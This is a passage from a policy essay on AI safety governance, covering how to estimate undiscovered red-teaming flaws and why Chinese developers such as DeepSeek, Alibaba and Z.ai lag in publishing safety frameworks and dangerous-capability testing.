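If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together the teams found 58, so about 42 remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Biologists use the same method to count animals. A developer could use it to tell skeptics roughly how far to trust its red-teaming. Companies have so far given skeptics little information of this kind.

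### Chinese developers

Most of these remedies are hardest to apply to Chinese developers, which build some of the strongest open-weight models. They work under a different government from their American rivals, and those rivals have reasons not to help them.

China's rules focus on the content that models produce for the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Official guidance from February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, called for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 questions had to be acceptable.

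Such a test can catch a chatbot that often produces banned or insulting content. It is badly suited to rare disasters, because a model that gave out usable weapon instructions once in fifty tries could still pass. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance.

Chinese companies have also made promises that go beyond these rules. In December 2024, 17 developers, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments. Pistillo quotes their pledge to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout a model's development and use. Z.ai had already signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

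By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had still not published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But all three got an F for risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

Lack of ability is a poor explanation for the lag. Alibaba is a very large company with its own security team, and Z.ai and DeepSeek can train advanced models. China also has safety specialists, such as Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who was one of the seven graders. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks that a Chinese developer could adapt. Inexperience may still slow the companies down, since many of the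 Chinese red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed were new to the field.

Incentives explain the evidence better. The reviewers thought the three companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. On current harms, which are closer to what the state regulates, Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C−, better than Meta's D−. They did worst in the areas where Chinese law had the fewest requirements. The institute's category also covers matters such as military use, and DeepSeek got only a D−, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

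The companies may also disagree with the reviewers about who should manage extreme risks. The reviewers criticized them for leaving these risks to the government and called this "complete passivity". A Chinese executive could answer that the government, not a private company, should decide which risks a society accepts. An executive might also think it unwise to publish danger thresholds before the government sets its own.

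In either case, the most promising remedy is a Chinese rule requiring dangerous-capability evaluations. The companies registered their services when the state required it, so they would probably comply with this rule too. But they might test narrowly, like some of the red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study, who worked through lists of banned words.

European law covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so a Chinese company that wants European business customers would have to comply. Georgetown University's CSET suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape expectations around the world, and a company that built a testing process for Europe might well use it everywhere. None of the three Chinese companies has signed the Code, so there is no example of this yet.

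Direct technical exchange with American developers faces political obstacles. Uuk reports in the October 2026 newsletter that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax" and that the US government opposes international regulation. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports them and is also pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. China nominated an adviser to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, whose list of participating countries does not include the United States.

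American companies have their own reason to want contact with developers abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop under the same verifiable terms. The companies could not verify compliance without exchanging technical information.

Safety knowledge is easiest to exchange when it can be written down, as with accounts of accidents, basic monitoring designs and general advice on testing. International standards bodies, in which both countries take part, could handle much of this exchange without close relations between the companies. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or advanced hacking are harder to share, because they require specialists to work together and could teach either side something dangerous. Chinese developers will probably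 have to rely on Chinese institutes for these tests, and people outside China will probably have to learn what they can by testing the open-weight models themselves.
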